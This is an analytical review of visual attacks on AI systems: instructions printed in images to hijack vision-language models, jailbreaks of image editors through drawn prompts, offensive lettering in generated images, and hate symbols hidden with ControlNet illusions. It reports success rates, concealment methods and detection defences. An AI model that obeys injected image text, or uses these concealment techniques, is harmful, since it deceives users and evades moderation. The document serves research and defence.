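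The wording of the instruction also mattered. The default instruction mentioned the kind of question the user was asking. A blunter version that told the model to disregard everything else did worse on most models, and Ovis-v2-16B's rate for "sorry" fell from 39.0% to zero. This fits the success of ICML's hidden instruction, which also suited the model's task.

The target word alone, without the rest of the instruction, had little effect on the answers, although a single word is enough to shift a CLIP-guided picture. In a language model, the effect seems to come mostly from the command. This comparison slightly understates the effect of single words, because they can mislead a model about an object without making it print the word.

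### How far the image results go

For the generated pictures, Cheng and colleagues again report CLIP scores, averaged over the two image tasks.

| Generator | No text | "naked" | "bloody" | "African" | "Asian" | "glasses" | "hat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnCLIP (DALL-E 2) | 16.79 | 18.42 | 17.28 | 21.55 | 20.19 | 20.12 | 23.57 |
| IP-Adapter, SD 1.5 | 16.33 | 20.68 | 17.53 | 20.24 | 20.30 | 16.55 | 21.94 |
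| IP-Adapter, SDXL | 17.27 | 20.34 | 17.11 | 20.57 | 22.19 | 20.24 | 22.78 |
| IP-Adapter, FLUX | 17.41 | 19.87 | 17.96 | 21.05 | 22.30 | 22.07 | 23.09 |

They write that all models' scores increased under attack. That is true of 23 of the 24 results, but SDXL's score for "bloody" fell from 17.27 to 17.11. Some of the increases are also tiny, such as 0.22 for "glasses" on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The fall may not be real, however, and some of the increases may be inflated. The study compares all six targets with a single clean score for each generator, but a picture without any text on it matches some words better than others. *Not Just Text* has a separate clean score for each word, and SDXL's clean pictures scored 16.36 for "bloody" and 19.53 for "Asian". Against those baselines, the score for "bloody" would have risen, and the increase for "Asian" would shrink from 4.92 to 2.66. This correction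 is rough because the two studies differ in their tasks and choice of portraits, but it suggests that the differences between targets in the table partly reflect the words themselves.

A change of one or two points also doesn't show how many pictures a viewer would see as altered. The average can rise because every picture changed slightly or because a few changed completely, and an operator would care much more about the second case. Cheng and colleagues measured how much each set of pictures differed from the originals. The difference grew for every target, including "bloody" on SDXL, but it can grow because the printed letters spoil the composition, even if nothing the attacker asked for appears.

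There is even less evidence on commercial image products. The researchers show pictures from GPT-4 and ByteDance's Dreamina that the printed instructions clearly influenced, including some made with text that people could barely see, but they give no success rate for either product. In the limitations section, they report that Midjourney and GPT-4o resisted the attack in the image task, again without figures. The attack therefore affected two of the four commercial products they tried, a more mixed result than the abstract suggests.

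GPT-4o's two results also show that resistance may not carry over between tasks. It resisted printed instructions when generating pictures but followed them in 60% of attempts when the instruction was to answer "sorry".

### Do models give pictures priority?

To explain their results, Cheng and colleagues suggest that models prioritize instructions in an image over typed ones, perhaps because of an imbalance between the parts of the model that handle vision and text. They did not test this conjecture by putting the same instruction in both places and checking which version the model followed more often.

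*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It compares attacks that use typed text, speech or text in the picture to push models towards a chosen wrong answer. On WorldSense, a set of questions about videos with sound, text in the picture worked best on Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 56.7%. Typed text worked best on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 46.6%, and on the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, at 76.9%. This variation suggests that models do not generally give priority to pictures. Recent models are still easy to mislead with text in pictures, though, at least when they answer questions.

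In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tested four vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude, with text in twelve font sizes and under ten kinds of distortion. Attacks succeeded more often when the picture of a sentence lay closer to the sentence itself in a shared numerical space like CLIP's (distance and success had correlations of −0.71 to −0.93). They argue that the outcome depends on whether the model can read the text and whether its safety training makes it refuse. These two abilities probably explain more than a ranking of channels does.

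A copying test by Cheng and colleagues complicates this account. The smaller models were good at copying out the instruction in the image, but they rarely followed it when asked something else. They could read the text and had no obvious reason to refuse to print "sorry". Perhaps they were too weak to connect an instruction in the picture with the user's question, much like GPT-2 in the older text tests. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since a middle-sized model was the most vulnerable in the InternVL and Ovis families.

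### Telling the model to ignore the text

The simplest defence is to add a line to the user's request that tells the model to ignore any text in the image. Cheng and colleagues tried this on all their models. For the target "sorry", GPT-4o's rate fell from 60.0% to 12.0%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 90.3% to 41.9%, and Ovis-v2-16B's from 39.0% to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 66.5% to 50.0%.

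GPT-4o usually followed the typed line, which counts against the idea that pictures take priority. That tendency is still a poor defence, because an attack with a 12% success rate has about an even chance of working at least once in six independent tries.

The extra line had almost no effect in the image generators. UnCLIP's score for "naked" was 18.42 without it and 18.58 with it. Across the four generators and six targets, the score rose in 13 cases and fell in 11, as one would expect if the line did nothing. *Not Just Text* reports the same failure with a shorter version of the line. This is probably because a CLIP-guided generator has no component that can follow such an instruction. CLIP converts the line into more numbers describing the requested picture, and the printed word has already affected the vector for the source image.

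Even when the line works, it can interfere with ordinary requests. A shop that uploads a photo of its menu and asks for a caption needs the model to read the menu.

### Instructions in ordinary photographs

An attacker who wants other people to upload a doctored photograph has to make the text in it hard to notice. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (March 2026), Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues measured how much less often the attack works when the text is hidden this way. They put instructions into everyday photographs from the COCO collection and sent the images to GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from before 2025. The instruction was always to print a fixed string instead of describing the picture.

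Twelve different wordings, displayed openly in neon purple letters across the middle of the photograph, succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts. The researchers then shrank the letters of the eight wordings that had succeeded at least 90% of the time. The average success rate was 37.9% at the largest reduced size, 10% at two-thirds of that size, and zero at one-third.

To hide the text, they used software that divides a photograph into regions, such as sky, water or pavement, and picked a large region with an even texture. They set the letters in a colour close to the background and tried three ways of choosing it:

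- Matching each letter to the patch directly behind it gave at most 19% success, or 25% when they spread the text over several regions.
- Blending the letters into the photograph pixel by pixel gave at most 10%.
- Using one colour for the whole text, slightly brighter than the region's average, gave 41%. This rose to 64% when the instruction also named the objects in the photograph and told the model to ignore them.

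When they used exactly the average colour, without the extra brightness, the last figure dropped from 64% to 18%. Making the text harder to see therefore makes the attack much less reliable.

The 64% needs two qualifications. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the text as nearly invisible but report no test with human viewers, so it's unknown how many people would have noticed it. They also sent each photograph without any typed request, so the printed instruction had to overcome only the model's tendency to describe a picture that arrives on its own. A real user would normally ask for something, such as a caption for a shop's website, and the instruction would have to override that request. Damianakis and Psounis wouldn't count the test as injection, because there was no request to override.

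### Current image editors

Makers of image editors have begun to accept instructions written on the picture itself. A user can circle a chair and write "make this blue" beside it. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether users could get forbidden edits this way while leaving the typed prompt empty. Safeguards failed to stop 80.9% of attempts on Google's Nano Banana Pro and about 70% on OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, although both models refused most of the same requests when they were typed.

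These were jailbreaks by users, but they show that recent commercial image editors can find and follow an instruction in an image, which an indirect attack would also require. They don't show what happens when a user types one request and a stranger has written another in the picture. OpenAI has since released newer image models.

Image editors' new ability to follow instructions drawn on a picture makes this kind of injection harder to prevent. An editor that ignored all writing in its source images would be safe from a stranger's note, but it would also ignore the user's own arrows and labels. To follow only the user's marks, the software would have to work out who made each one, and the pixels don't record that.

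### A note on one's own photograph

Some people have a good reason to plant words in a picture. In *Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions* (2025), Glazko and Mankoff consider people in photographs that someone else gives to an AI tool. The tool may describe a non-binary person as a woman, and that person isn't there to correct it.

With permission, the researchers used a photograph of a non-binary, autistic member of their team. They printed a note in small black type on the person's dark jacket. A long version politely asked for gender-neutral language and a positive mention of autism. A short version, more like a badge, gave the person's pronouns and a few words about them. The researchers gave the plain and altered photographs to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Advanced Flash 2.0 and Be My Eyes, an app that describes images. Each time, they asked for a description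 and then, in the same conversation, for a story, a professional biography and a dialogue in which the person introduces themselves.

Without a note, the tools mostly described a woman, and none mentioned autism. With the short note, all three tools included both parts of the person's identity in the story, biography and dialogue, though Gemini once mixed "she" and "they". The long note worked on Gemini and Be My Eyes, but GPT-4o went back to describing a woman in its later answers. As a side effect of the successful notes, the stories and biographies often gave the person a job in diversity work, and some treated disability as a source of inspiration for others.

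One photograph can't show how often such notes work, and these tools have changed since. The case is more useful as a test of the definition. The long note is fully an indirect injection, because a third party planted a request in an image and it changed what the user received. The short note is more doubtful. A model that reads "they/them" on a jacket and writes "they" may have used the picture as evidence, as a person would when describing someone wearing a real badge. Gemini's story even described the note as a pin on the person's lapel.

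Glazko and Mankoff call this resistance, and it seems to have harmed no one, since the user asked for a description and got a more accurate one. But the tools could not check the note, and someone could use the same method to pass as a doctor. A filter that removed all text from photographs would prevent this, but it would also erase a real badge that someone had chosen to wear.

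## Offensive lettering in generated images

Image generators also draw words on shop signs, T-shirts, book covers and posters, and an attacker may want an insult to appear there. A few years ago this was unlikely to work, because image generators could hardly spell.

### How image generators learned to spell

A text encoder, such as CLIP, splits an image generator's prompt into tokens, many of them whole words, and turns these into numbers, so the generator doesn't normally receive the letters. To paint "bakery" on a shopfront, it has to produce six letter shapes in the right order from numbers that mostly describe what a bakery is. It can learn the spelling of common words from captioned photographs, but rare words appear in them too seldom.

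In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), Liu, Garrette and colleagues tested this explanation by training image generators with encoders that receive individual characters. These generators were over 30 percentage points more accurate on rare words than competing models, despite training on far fewer examples. Other developers improved spelling by adding encoders or using stronger ones, including T5, a large language model. According to *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (October 2026), drawing text is now a native capability of image generators, but safety benchmarks still rarely cover its risks.

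When an image prompt includes words for a sign, the model is meant to copy those words, while the rest of the prompt describes the scene. Developers had built their image filters mainly to catch nudity and violence, so the filters check what a picture depicts and treat a panda holding up a sign as harmless, whatever the sign says.

### ToxicBench

The main study of this gap is *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, by Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues. It first appeared in February 2025, and AAAI, a large AI conference, published it in March 2026. The team tested four diffusion models: Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), SDXL, FLUX and DeepFloyd IF. All four drew insults, slurs and sexual terms when prompted to. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

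To measure the problem, the team built a set of prompts called ToxicBench. It has 218 templates, such as a little panda holding a sign with a blank for the word. The researchers took 437 offensive words from public lists, all of which Detoxify, a toxicity classifier for text, scored above 0.9 out of 1. GPT-4 supplied a harmless counterpart for each word, close to it in meaning and spelling. The researchers used 100 of the word pairs for testing and 337 for training. Combining these with the templates gives 21,800 test prompt pairs and 73,466 training pairs. They also used a separate list of 100 ordinary words, such as "road" and "belt", to check whether a safety measure damages harmless text.

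The researchers then ran three kinds of filter on pictures made from the offensive prompts. Two are image filters designed for unsafe scenes, and the third extracts the text from the picture with OCR and passes it to Detoxify. An extended version of the paper, by Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), adds Infinity, a generator that builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise.

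| Generator | Multiheaded Detector | Stable Diffusion filter | OCR and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16.24% | 46.45% | 90.83% |
| SD3 | 13.95% | 33.18% | 76.43% |
| Infinity | 9.67% | 31.23% | 64.78% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.40% | 34.32% | 60.64% |
| SDXL | 6.63% | 27.45% | 49.66% |

The Stable Diffusion filter did better than the other image filter because it uses CLIP, which can recognize text in images, but it still missed more than half of the pictures from each generator.

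### Why each filter fails

The obvious first step is to block offensive words in the prompt, and Detoxify flagged 100% of the benchmark's words when given them as typed text. This result was guaranteed because the researchers had used Detoxify to choose the words. The case against prompt filters therefore relies on argument and on examples from outside the benchmark.

Many words are offensive only in certain contexts. "Donkey" is fine on a farmyard sign but an insult under a portrait of the mayor. A classifier that sees only the word must either allow the insult or block harmless uses too. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (2024) reports that all the generators it tested produced pictures whose scene and words were harmless separately but unsafe together, with success rates from around 10% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues add that prompt filters slow the service down, and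 that anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the filter out.

Checking the text in the finished image with OCR and a toxicity classifier avoids some of these problems, but it can miss an offensive word if the generator draws it incorrectly or the OCR software misreads it. If the generator writes "LOSSER" or bends the letters around a coffee mug, the classifier may receive a string it has never seen, even though a person can still read the insult. Kumar and colleagues show SD3 images that people recognise as offensive although the extracted text scored below 0.1 for toxicity.

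However, some of the pictures that OCR missed probably contained no readable insult, because SDXL spells badly. In a small user study by the same team, people judged 78.67% of the pictures from offensive prompts to be unsafe, so about a fifth showed nothing they recognised as offensive.

The OCR column also gives a rough minimum for how often each generator draws a recognisable insult on request, which for FLUX is about nine times in ten. OCR caught FLUX's insults most often because clear letters are easier to read for software as well as people. OCR may therefore work better on current generators than these figures suggest, at least when the attacker asks for ordinary lettering.

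An attacker who knows about the filter will word the prompt differently. The user study included prompts in which the researchers had deliberately misspelt the offensive words, for instance by replacing a letter with a digit. People still judged 76.41% of the resulting pictures unsafe, so a misspelling that may get past a word filter barely weakens the effect on human viewers.

Kumar and colleagues mention multimodal language models as another way to check images but don't include one in their comparison. Such a model can process the sign's text and the scene together, as the donkey example requires.

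### Safety training made for scenes

A developer can also change the generator itself so that it no longer produces the content. Kumar and colleagues tried three existing methods, two from research on images and one from research on language models. To compare them, they needed to measure how much each method alters the lettering.

The team's metric, NGramLD, adapts Levenshtein distance, the edit count that Sandoval and colleagues used to score hijacked text. Ordinary Levenshtein distance works badly on a picture with a lot of text. If a shop window reads "FRESH BREAD LOSR DAILY", the whole string is 19 edits away from "LOSER", although anyone can see the insult. NGramLD instead compares the target with each short run of words in the OCR output and keeps the smallest distance, which here is 1. A good safety method should raise this distance a lot for offensive words and hardly at all for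 harmless ones.

AURA, the method from language models, finds the neurons that respond more strongly to toxic text and reduces their activity. On SD3 it raised the edit distance by 2.56 for offensive words and 2.20 for harmless ones, so it damaged harmless lettering almost as much as offensive lettering. On FLUX it had almost no effect, with changes of 0.07 and 0.09.

Safe-CLIP retrains the CLIP text encoder so that an unsafe prompt ends up near a safe one in the numerical space. It raised the distances on SD3 by 2.87 and 2.65. (The paper's before-and-after values for Safe-CLIP don't match these increases, so they are less reliable than the others.)

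The third method, ESD, fine-tunes a generator to steer away from a named concept. It cannot run on SD3, which handles noise differently, so the researchers used the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. The increases of 3.30 for offensive words and 2.10 for harmless ones look like the best result of the three methods, although Stable Diffusion 1.4 spelled poorly even without ESD, with harmless words already 3.24 edits off on average.

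The generator may copy a string without depending much on its meaning, which would explain these failures. Removing the concept of nudity from a model changes what it draws when a prompt mentions nudity. But an insult on a sign uses the same letters as other words, so a method that disrupts how the model draws those letters will also disrupt "road" and "belt". Kumar and colleagues don't test this explanation directly, but it fits the near-equal damage from AURA and Safe-CLIP.

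The measure also makes every method look slightly better than it is, because the offensive test words are longer than the harmless ones (2.69 tokens on average, compared with 1.10) and so have more letters to lose. A method that removed all text equally would still show a larger increase for offensive words.

### Training on pairs of pictures

The team's own remedy teaches the generator to draw a different word. It needs pairs of pictures that differ only in their lettering. To make each pair, the researchers generate a picture from an offensive prompt and store the network's intermediate values. They then swap the offensive word for its harmless partner and generate again, reusing the stored values. The second picture has the same panda and sign, but the word on the sign is harmless.

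In each training step, they add noise to the offensive picture and give the model the offensive prompt, but they grade its answer against the harmless picture:

loss = ‖w(t) × (model's predicted picture − harmless picture)‖²

Here t is the amount of noise and w(t) is a weight meant to favour the middle and later stages of denoising, when letters become clear. After training on enough examples, the model draws something else when asked for an insult, without changing the rest of the scene.

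The researchers trained only the layers that draw text. Earlier work had traced lettering to one attention layer in SD3, one in DeepFloyd IF and three in SDXL. Attention layers are the parts of the network that relate the picture to the prompt. The researchers added small trainable components called LoRA to these layers. LoRA leaves a layer's original table of weights, W, unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. Training took 33 hours for SD3 on two A100 graphics processors.

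The choice of layers mattered a great deal. When Kumar and colleagues trained all of SD3's attention layers instead, training took more than twice as long, yet the distance rose by only 0.49 for offensive words, compared with 1.10 for harmless words.

The first version of the paper used a different remedy, which retrained the CLIP text encoder to give an offensive prompt nearly the same vector as its harmless partner and left the image-generating layers unchanged. The table compares both remedies by the increase in distance and by the change in CLIP score for harmless prompts. The AAAI paper and the extended version report different results for the layer method.

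| Remedy and generator | Version | Offensive words | Harmless words | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, SD3 | AAAI | +3.63 | +2.07 | −6.32 |
| Layers, DeepFloyd IF | AAAI | +4.72 | +3.78 | −8.17 |
| Layers, SDXL | AAAI | +5.69 | +4.75 | −10.75 |
| Layers, SD3 | extended | +6.90 | +4.80 | −18.80 |
| Layers, DeepFloyd IF | extended | +4.78 | +3.54 | −15.58 |
| Layers, SDXL | extended | +5.71 | +4.63 | −20.01 |
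| Text encoder, SD3 | extended | +2.05 | +0.75 | −0.40 |

The layer method separates offensive from harmless words better than AURA does. In the AAAI results on SD3, its increase for offensive words was 1.56 edits larger than for harmless words, compared with 0.36 for AURA. On SDXL, AURA's attention-layer version damaged harmless words more than offensive ones.

The AAAI paper's claim that the method works on DeepFloyd IF and SDXL "without sacrificing benign quality" is much harder to accept. On SDXL, the method moved harmless words 4.75 edits further from their correct spelling, which is more than the number of letters in a word like "road". The extended version shows even larger losses in how well the pictures match their prompts.

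Kumar and colleagues prefer the layer method to retraining the text encoder because it produces a wider gap between offensive and harmless words, measured in edits from the correct spelling (2.10 against 1.40, though their own figures for the encoder give 1.30). An operator might reasonably choose the encoder instead, because retraining it left harmless lettering nearly intact, and a poster tool needs to spell ordinary words like "road". But it also left the offensive words only about three edits from their correct spelling, so a viewer could probably still read many of them.

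The encoder remedy has a more serious weakness. SD3 uses T5 as well as two CLIP encoders, and the researchers had to switch T5 off for the test because it would otherwise have passed the original prompt to the generator unchanged. The starting values are the same as in their other SD3 tests, so it is unclear how much of the change came from retraining and how much from losing T5.

### What still gets through

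In the user study, seven volunteers with technical backgrounds each viewed 300 pictures from before the layer remedy and the matching 300 from after it. They judged 78.67% of the pictures from offensive prompts unsafe before the remedy and 26.56% after it. For misspelt offensive words, which the training had not included, the share fell from 76.41% to 11.45%. The share of harmless text they could read also fell, from 83.43% to 55.40%.

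The remedy removed about two thirds of the visible insults and made about a third of the readable harmless text unreadable. Kumar and colleagues call the damage to harmless text moderate. That may be fair for a research model, but few operators could sell a design tool that garbles nearly half of its signs. The volunteer study's results are identical in both versions of the paper, although the automatic measurements differ, so it's unclear which set of trained models the volunteers judged.

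Neither version reports results for the layer remedy on FLUX, which renders text most accurately of the four diffusion models and is the most likely to produce a legible insult. Kumar and colleagues also say they offer no formal guarantee for future models.

They present the remedy as protection for open models, where users can remove filters. It does protect a model distributed with the changes built in, but anyone who wants insults can still use the original SD3 and SDXL weights, which are already in circulation. The remedy is more useful to an operator who runs an open model on its own servers and wants to guard against requests that its customers never meant to make.

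### What the study shows about injection

Two things have to happen for an injected insult to appear in a picture. The attacker's request has to reach the image model against the wishes of the user or the operator, perhaps through a sentence in a client's brief that a language model copies into the image prompt. Then the image model has to draw the word legibly, without a filter stopping the picture. The attack success rate is the product of the two:

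attack success rate = share of attempts in which the request gets through × share of those in which the word appears

ToxicBench measures only the second part, whether a generator will draw an insult that someone has requested. Every offensive prompt includes an open request for the word, and the tests contain no doctored brief, retrieved page or system prompt to override. The paper says that generators can "inadvertently" produce offensive text, but it doesn't report a baseline rate for harmless prompts.

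A generator that draws a requested offensive word nine times in ten, as FLUX did, offers almost no protection of its own, so an operator depends on whatever safeguards come before and after it. If a planted sentence gets an offensive word into the image prompt in 10% of attempts, the word would appear in about 9% of the resulting images, assuming that the generator draws the planted word as often as those in ToxicBench and no filter blocks it.

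That assumption could be wrong in either direction. ToxicBench prompts are short, about 11 tokens on average, and feature the word prominently. A language model that turns a brief into an image prompt might refuse to pass on a slur, or soften it, but it might pass on a milder insult such as "loser" unchanged.

Changing the model's weights has the advantage that it works against injection in the same way whoever made the request. A filter on the final image prompt shares this advantage, takes far fewer resources and does not affect how the model draws lettering. Both depend on recognising the word as offensive, so neither would catch a cereal advert with "now with real gravel" on the box, which contains no rude words but could harm the brand more than a swear word.

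## Shapes and symbols hidden in generated images

A picture can contain an insult without any lettering for OCR to read. One well-known AI-generated image shows people on a city street at night whose clothes form the word "OBEY" when seen from a distance. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) hid slurs and hate symbols in ordinary scenes in the same way in *Hate in Plain Sight*, the main study of this technique.

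The illusion works because a picture has both a coarse pattern of broad light and dark areas and a fine pattern of details such as faces, leaves and bricks. Close up, a viewer mostly notices the details. From a distance, or through half-closed eyes, the details blend together and only the broad areas remain. The maker therefore puts the symbol in the coarse pattern and the scene in the fine one.

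### ControlNet

The usual tool for this is ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, designed so that artists could fix the composition of a picture with an outline or a human pose. It leaves the original diffusion model unchanged and trains a copy of some of its layers to respond to a guide image. For one block of the network, the result is roughly:

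output = F(x) + s × C(x, c)

F is the original block, x is its input, c is the guide image, C is the trained copy's contribution and s is the strength. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) describes how the copy connects to the original through layers whose weights all start at zero. C is therefore zero at the start of training, and the model generates the same images as before.

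If the prompt describes a forest and the guide image shows a dark letter L, the model can satisfy both by drawing shaded trunks inside the L and sunlit leaves around it. The L disappears into the forest if the guide image's strength is set low and looks stamped on if it is set high. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) used strengths between 1.2 and 1.4 because people couldn't see the hidden content below that range and the pictures looked unnatural above it. Qu and colleagues got their largest share of subtle images between 0.8 and 1.0, so these numbers don't carry over from one set-up to another.

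### "Hate in Plain Sight"

Qu and colleagues collected 62 hate messages: 23 slurs or phrases and 39 pictures of symbols. They used Stable Diffusion and ControlNet to combine each message with each of 30 descriptions of harmless scenes, producing 1,860 images. They switched off Stable Diffusion's safety checker while generating the images. When they turned it back on, it blocked only 3.0% of them.

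Three members of the research team labelled every image independently, and the majority decided. In the first round, they labelled an image high visibility if they could immediately see a message from the list in the original picture. In the second round, they checked blurred and shrunken versions of the remaining images and labelled an image low visibility if a message appeared only in those versions. The labellers agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.783 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

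| Hidden message | High visibility | Low visibility | Not visible | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs and phrases | 248 | 356 | 86 | 87.5% |
| Symbols | 783 | 184 | 203 | 82.6% |
| All | 1,031 | 540 | 289 | 84.5% |

Most of the successful symbols were obvious, while most of the successful slurs were subtle. This may be mostly due to the strength setting, which the researchers set to 0.9 for the words and 1.1 for the symbols. The labellers knew which messages to look for, so a designer who asked for a forest would probably miss more of them.

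The team then gave the 1,571 successful images to six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models. The table shows how often each classifier flagged the same messages when they were displayed openly and when they were hidden in a scene. It also includes two of the vision-language models, with results averaged over three direct questions.

| Detector | Words, open | Words, hidden | Symbols, open | Symbols, hidden |
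|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft, multimodal | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft, image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

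All four commercial classifiers missed most of the messages even when they weren't hidden, so the illusion explains only part of their failure. GPT-4o's perfect score on unhidden messages was guaranteed, because the researchers had used it to discard candidates it did not classify as hateful. Q16, an open-source classifier, did best on the hidden messages, but its result is also doubtful. It flagged 23.4% of the obvious slurs and 19.1% of the subtle ones, a smaller drop than expected if it were detecting the slurs themselves. It may have been responding partly to the scenes, some of which showed things like damaged buildings.

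LLaVA-Next had the best results of any vision-language model, 10.2% for words and 9.0% for symbols, when the prompt told it to imagine blurring the picture, shrinking it and raising the contrast. The same prompt lowered GPT-4o's results to 0.4%. These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

A test with harmless content helps explain the failure. The researchers hid single digits in 260 pictures and asked the models what was there. Every model named the digit less than 10% of the time. The models had no safety reason to avoid naming a digit, so they probably failed to detect it.

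### Why detectors miss the shape

Many of these detectors use CLIP to turn a picture into numbers. Qu and colleagues found that CLIP places images of the same scene close together even when their hidden messages differ. They suggest this is because CLIP was trained on captions, which usually describe the most obvious content. For example, someone captioning a photograph of a forest writes about the trees, not about shadows that resemble a letter.

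Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, measured where CLIP's attention goes. For plain characters on a white background, nearly all of the regions with the most attention lay on the characters. In illusions, the share was 59.6%, and it rose to 73.7% when the researchers removed fine detail and kept the coarse pattern. The hidden character had not changed, so this is good evidence that the detail draws CLIP's attention away from it.

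### A letter in a forest

Blurring or shrinking an image before checking it has roughly the same effect as a person stepping back from it. Suppose a poster tool returns a forest scene 512 pixels wide with a large L in it. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the trees' brightness averages 110 inside the L and 140 outside it. The leaves form patches about 4 pixels across, whose brightness varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 40. At full size, the 30-point difference is hard to distinguish from the variation between patches.

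Shrinking the picture to 32 pixels wide replaces each block of 16 × 16 pixels with its average. Each block holds 16 leaf patches, and averaging 16 independent values divides their spread by √16, or 4, so the variation falls from 40 to 10. The difference between the L and its surroundings is still 30, so the letter stands out. A blur also averages neighbouring pixels, but without shrinking the picture. Histogram equalization, a contrast adjustment, can then spread the remaining greys across the full range from black to white.

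Too much shrinking destroys the letter. If its strokes are 60 pixels wide and the picture shrinks to 8 pixels across, each new pixel covers a block of 64 × 64 old ones and mixes the stroke with the forest beside it. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with blurs of different widths on faint outlines of animals and objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, named 2.3% of the outlines after a blur of 4 pixels, 15.0% after 16 pixels and 2.1% after 48. The best blur width depends on the size of the shape, which isn't known in advance.

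### How well blurring and shrinking work

Qu and colleagues tried blurring, shrinking, contrast changes, edge detection and several combinations. A blur followed by histogram equalization worked best, raising GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%.

Li and colleagues reported even better results from shrinking alone. Eleven models recognised at most 5.36% of the text or objects hidden in 112 images before shrinking, and 91% to 100% once the images were 32 to 128 pixels wide. Their procedure allowed a follow-up question that named the hidden content, which may have inflated these results. When Liu and colleagues tested 84 of the images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B without such hints, the model named at most 30.4% of the objects and 57.1% of the words at any size. Liu and colleagues also scored objects more strictly, so the hints may account for only part of the gap.

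For a larger test, Liu and colleagues hid words and outlines in 6,000 generated images, using three ControlNet strengths. The figures below are for the same Qwen model, which had to name the hidden content.

| Hidden content and strength | Original picture | Shrunk to 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, 1.0 | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Outline, 1.5 | 5.5% | 18.1% |
| Outline, 2.0 | 12.3% | 37.4% |
| Word, 1.0 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
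| Word, 1.5 | 0.7% | 68.8% |
| Word, 2.0 | 6.9% | 82.9% |

Shrinking helps a lot with strong words but very little with faint outlines. The combination Qu and colleagues recommend did somewhat better on the outlines, at 10.1%. These failures might matter less than they appear, because Li and colleagues found that people couldn't see content below a strength of 1.2 in images made with much the same tools. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether people could see the hidden content in their images.

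Their own remedy is a small network that reconstructs the guide image from a finished picture, which a vision-language model then names. This raised accuracy on faint outlines to 45.4%. But the network was trained on images made with one ControlNet, and on images from another, accuracy across all strengths was only 4.8%, less than the 12.2% from simply shrinking the picture. An attacker could therefore evade it by using a different ControlNet.

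### False alarms

A real forest can also contain an L, such as where a dark trunk meets a fallen log. Averaging preserves that L as well as one made with ControlNet, and a model asked to find a hidden letter may report it. Simple shapes are the most likely to arise by chance.

The detection rates Qu and colleagues report for blurring cover only hateful images, so they don't show how many harmless images the same filter would flag. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) tested fixed filters on a mix of images with hidden hateful content and images with hidden digits. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful images caught and the share of harmless images passed. The best fixed filter reached only about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

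Liu and colleagues measured false alarms on pictures with nothing hidden in them. They told the model that the image contained a hidden animal or object but allowed it to answer "none". With pictures shrunk to 40 pixels, the model reported a hidden animal or object in 10.5% of 10,000 ordinary photographs and in 1.3% of scenes with dense textures, such as forest canopy, brick and gravel. The rate may have been higher for ordinary photographs because many of them show a real animal or object, which the model could name as the hidden one. When asked the same question about pictures that did contain faint outlines, the model correctly named 0.7% of the outlines. A less leading question might produce fewer false alarms.

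Even a better detector would flag mostly harmless pictures, because hidden symbols are presumably rare. With the reconstruction network, the model reported something in 61.5% of pictures with a faint outline and in 5.3% of ordinary photographs. At those rates, if 100 of every 100,000 pictures had a hidden shape, it would flag about 62 of them and some 5,300 pictures without one. A human reviewer would have to look at about 87 flagged pictures to find each hidden shape, and that shape might itself be harmless, such as a panda.

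Training a detector on known symbols reduces this problem. Qu and colleagues retrained CLIP on about 3,000 illusions, half hateful and half harmless, and reached 93.8% accuracy, though they warn that such a small set could lead to overfitting. Chen and Soydaner's system makes seven versions of each picture, learns which to rely on, and compares them with a library of known slurs and symbols. It reached 93.2% balanced accuracy but did worse on unfamiliar families of symbols. The harmless images in both tests were other illusions, so neither test measured how often the detectors would flag ordinary photos.

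### Newer vision-language models

Models from 2025 still almost never recognized these shapes. Tu and colleagues hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in realistic scenes and abstract textures, then tested six models and ten people on the images.

| Reader | Plain characters | Hidden in texture | Hidden in a scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1% | 9.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9% | 25.8% | 5.2% |
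| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7% | 20.0% | 4.4% |
| People | not tested | 99.5% | 99.0% |

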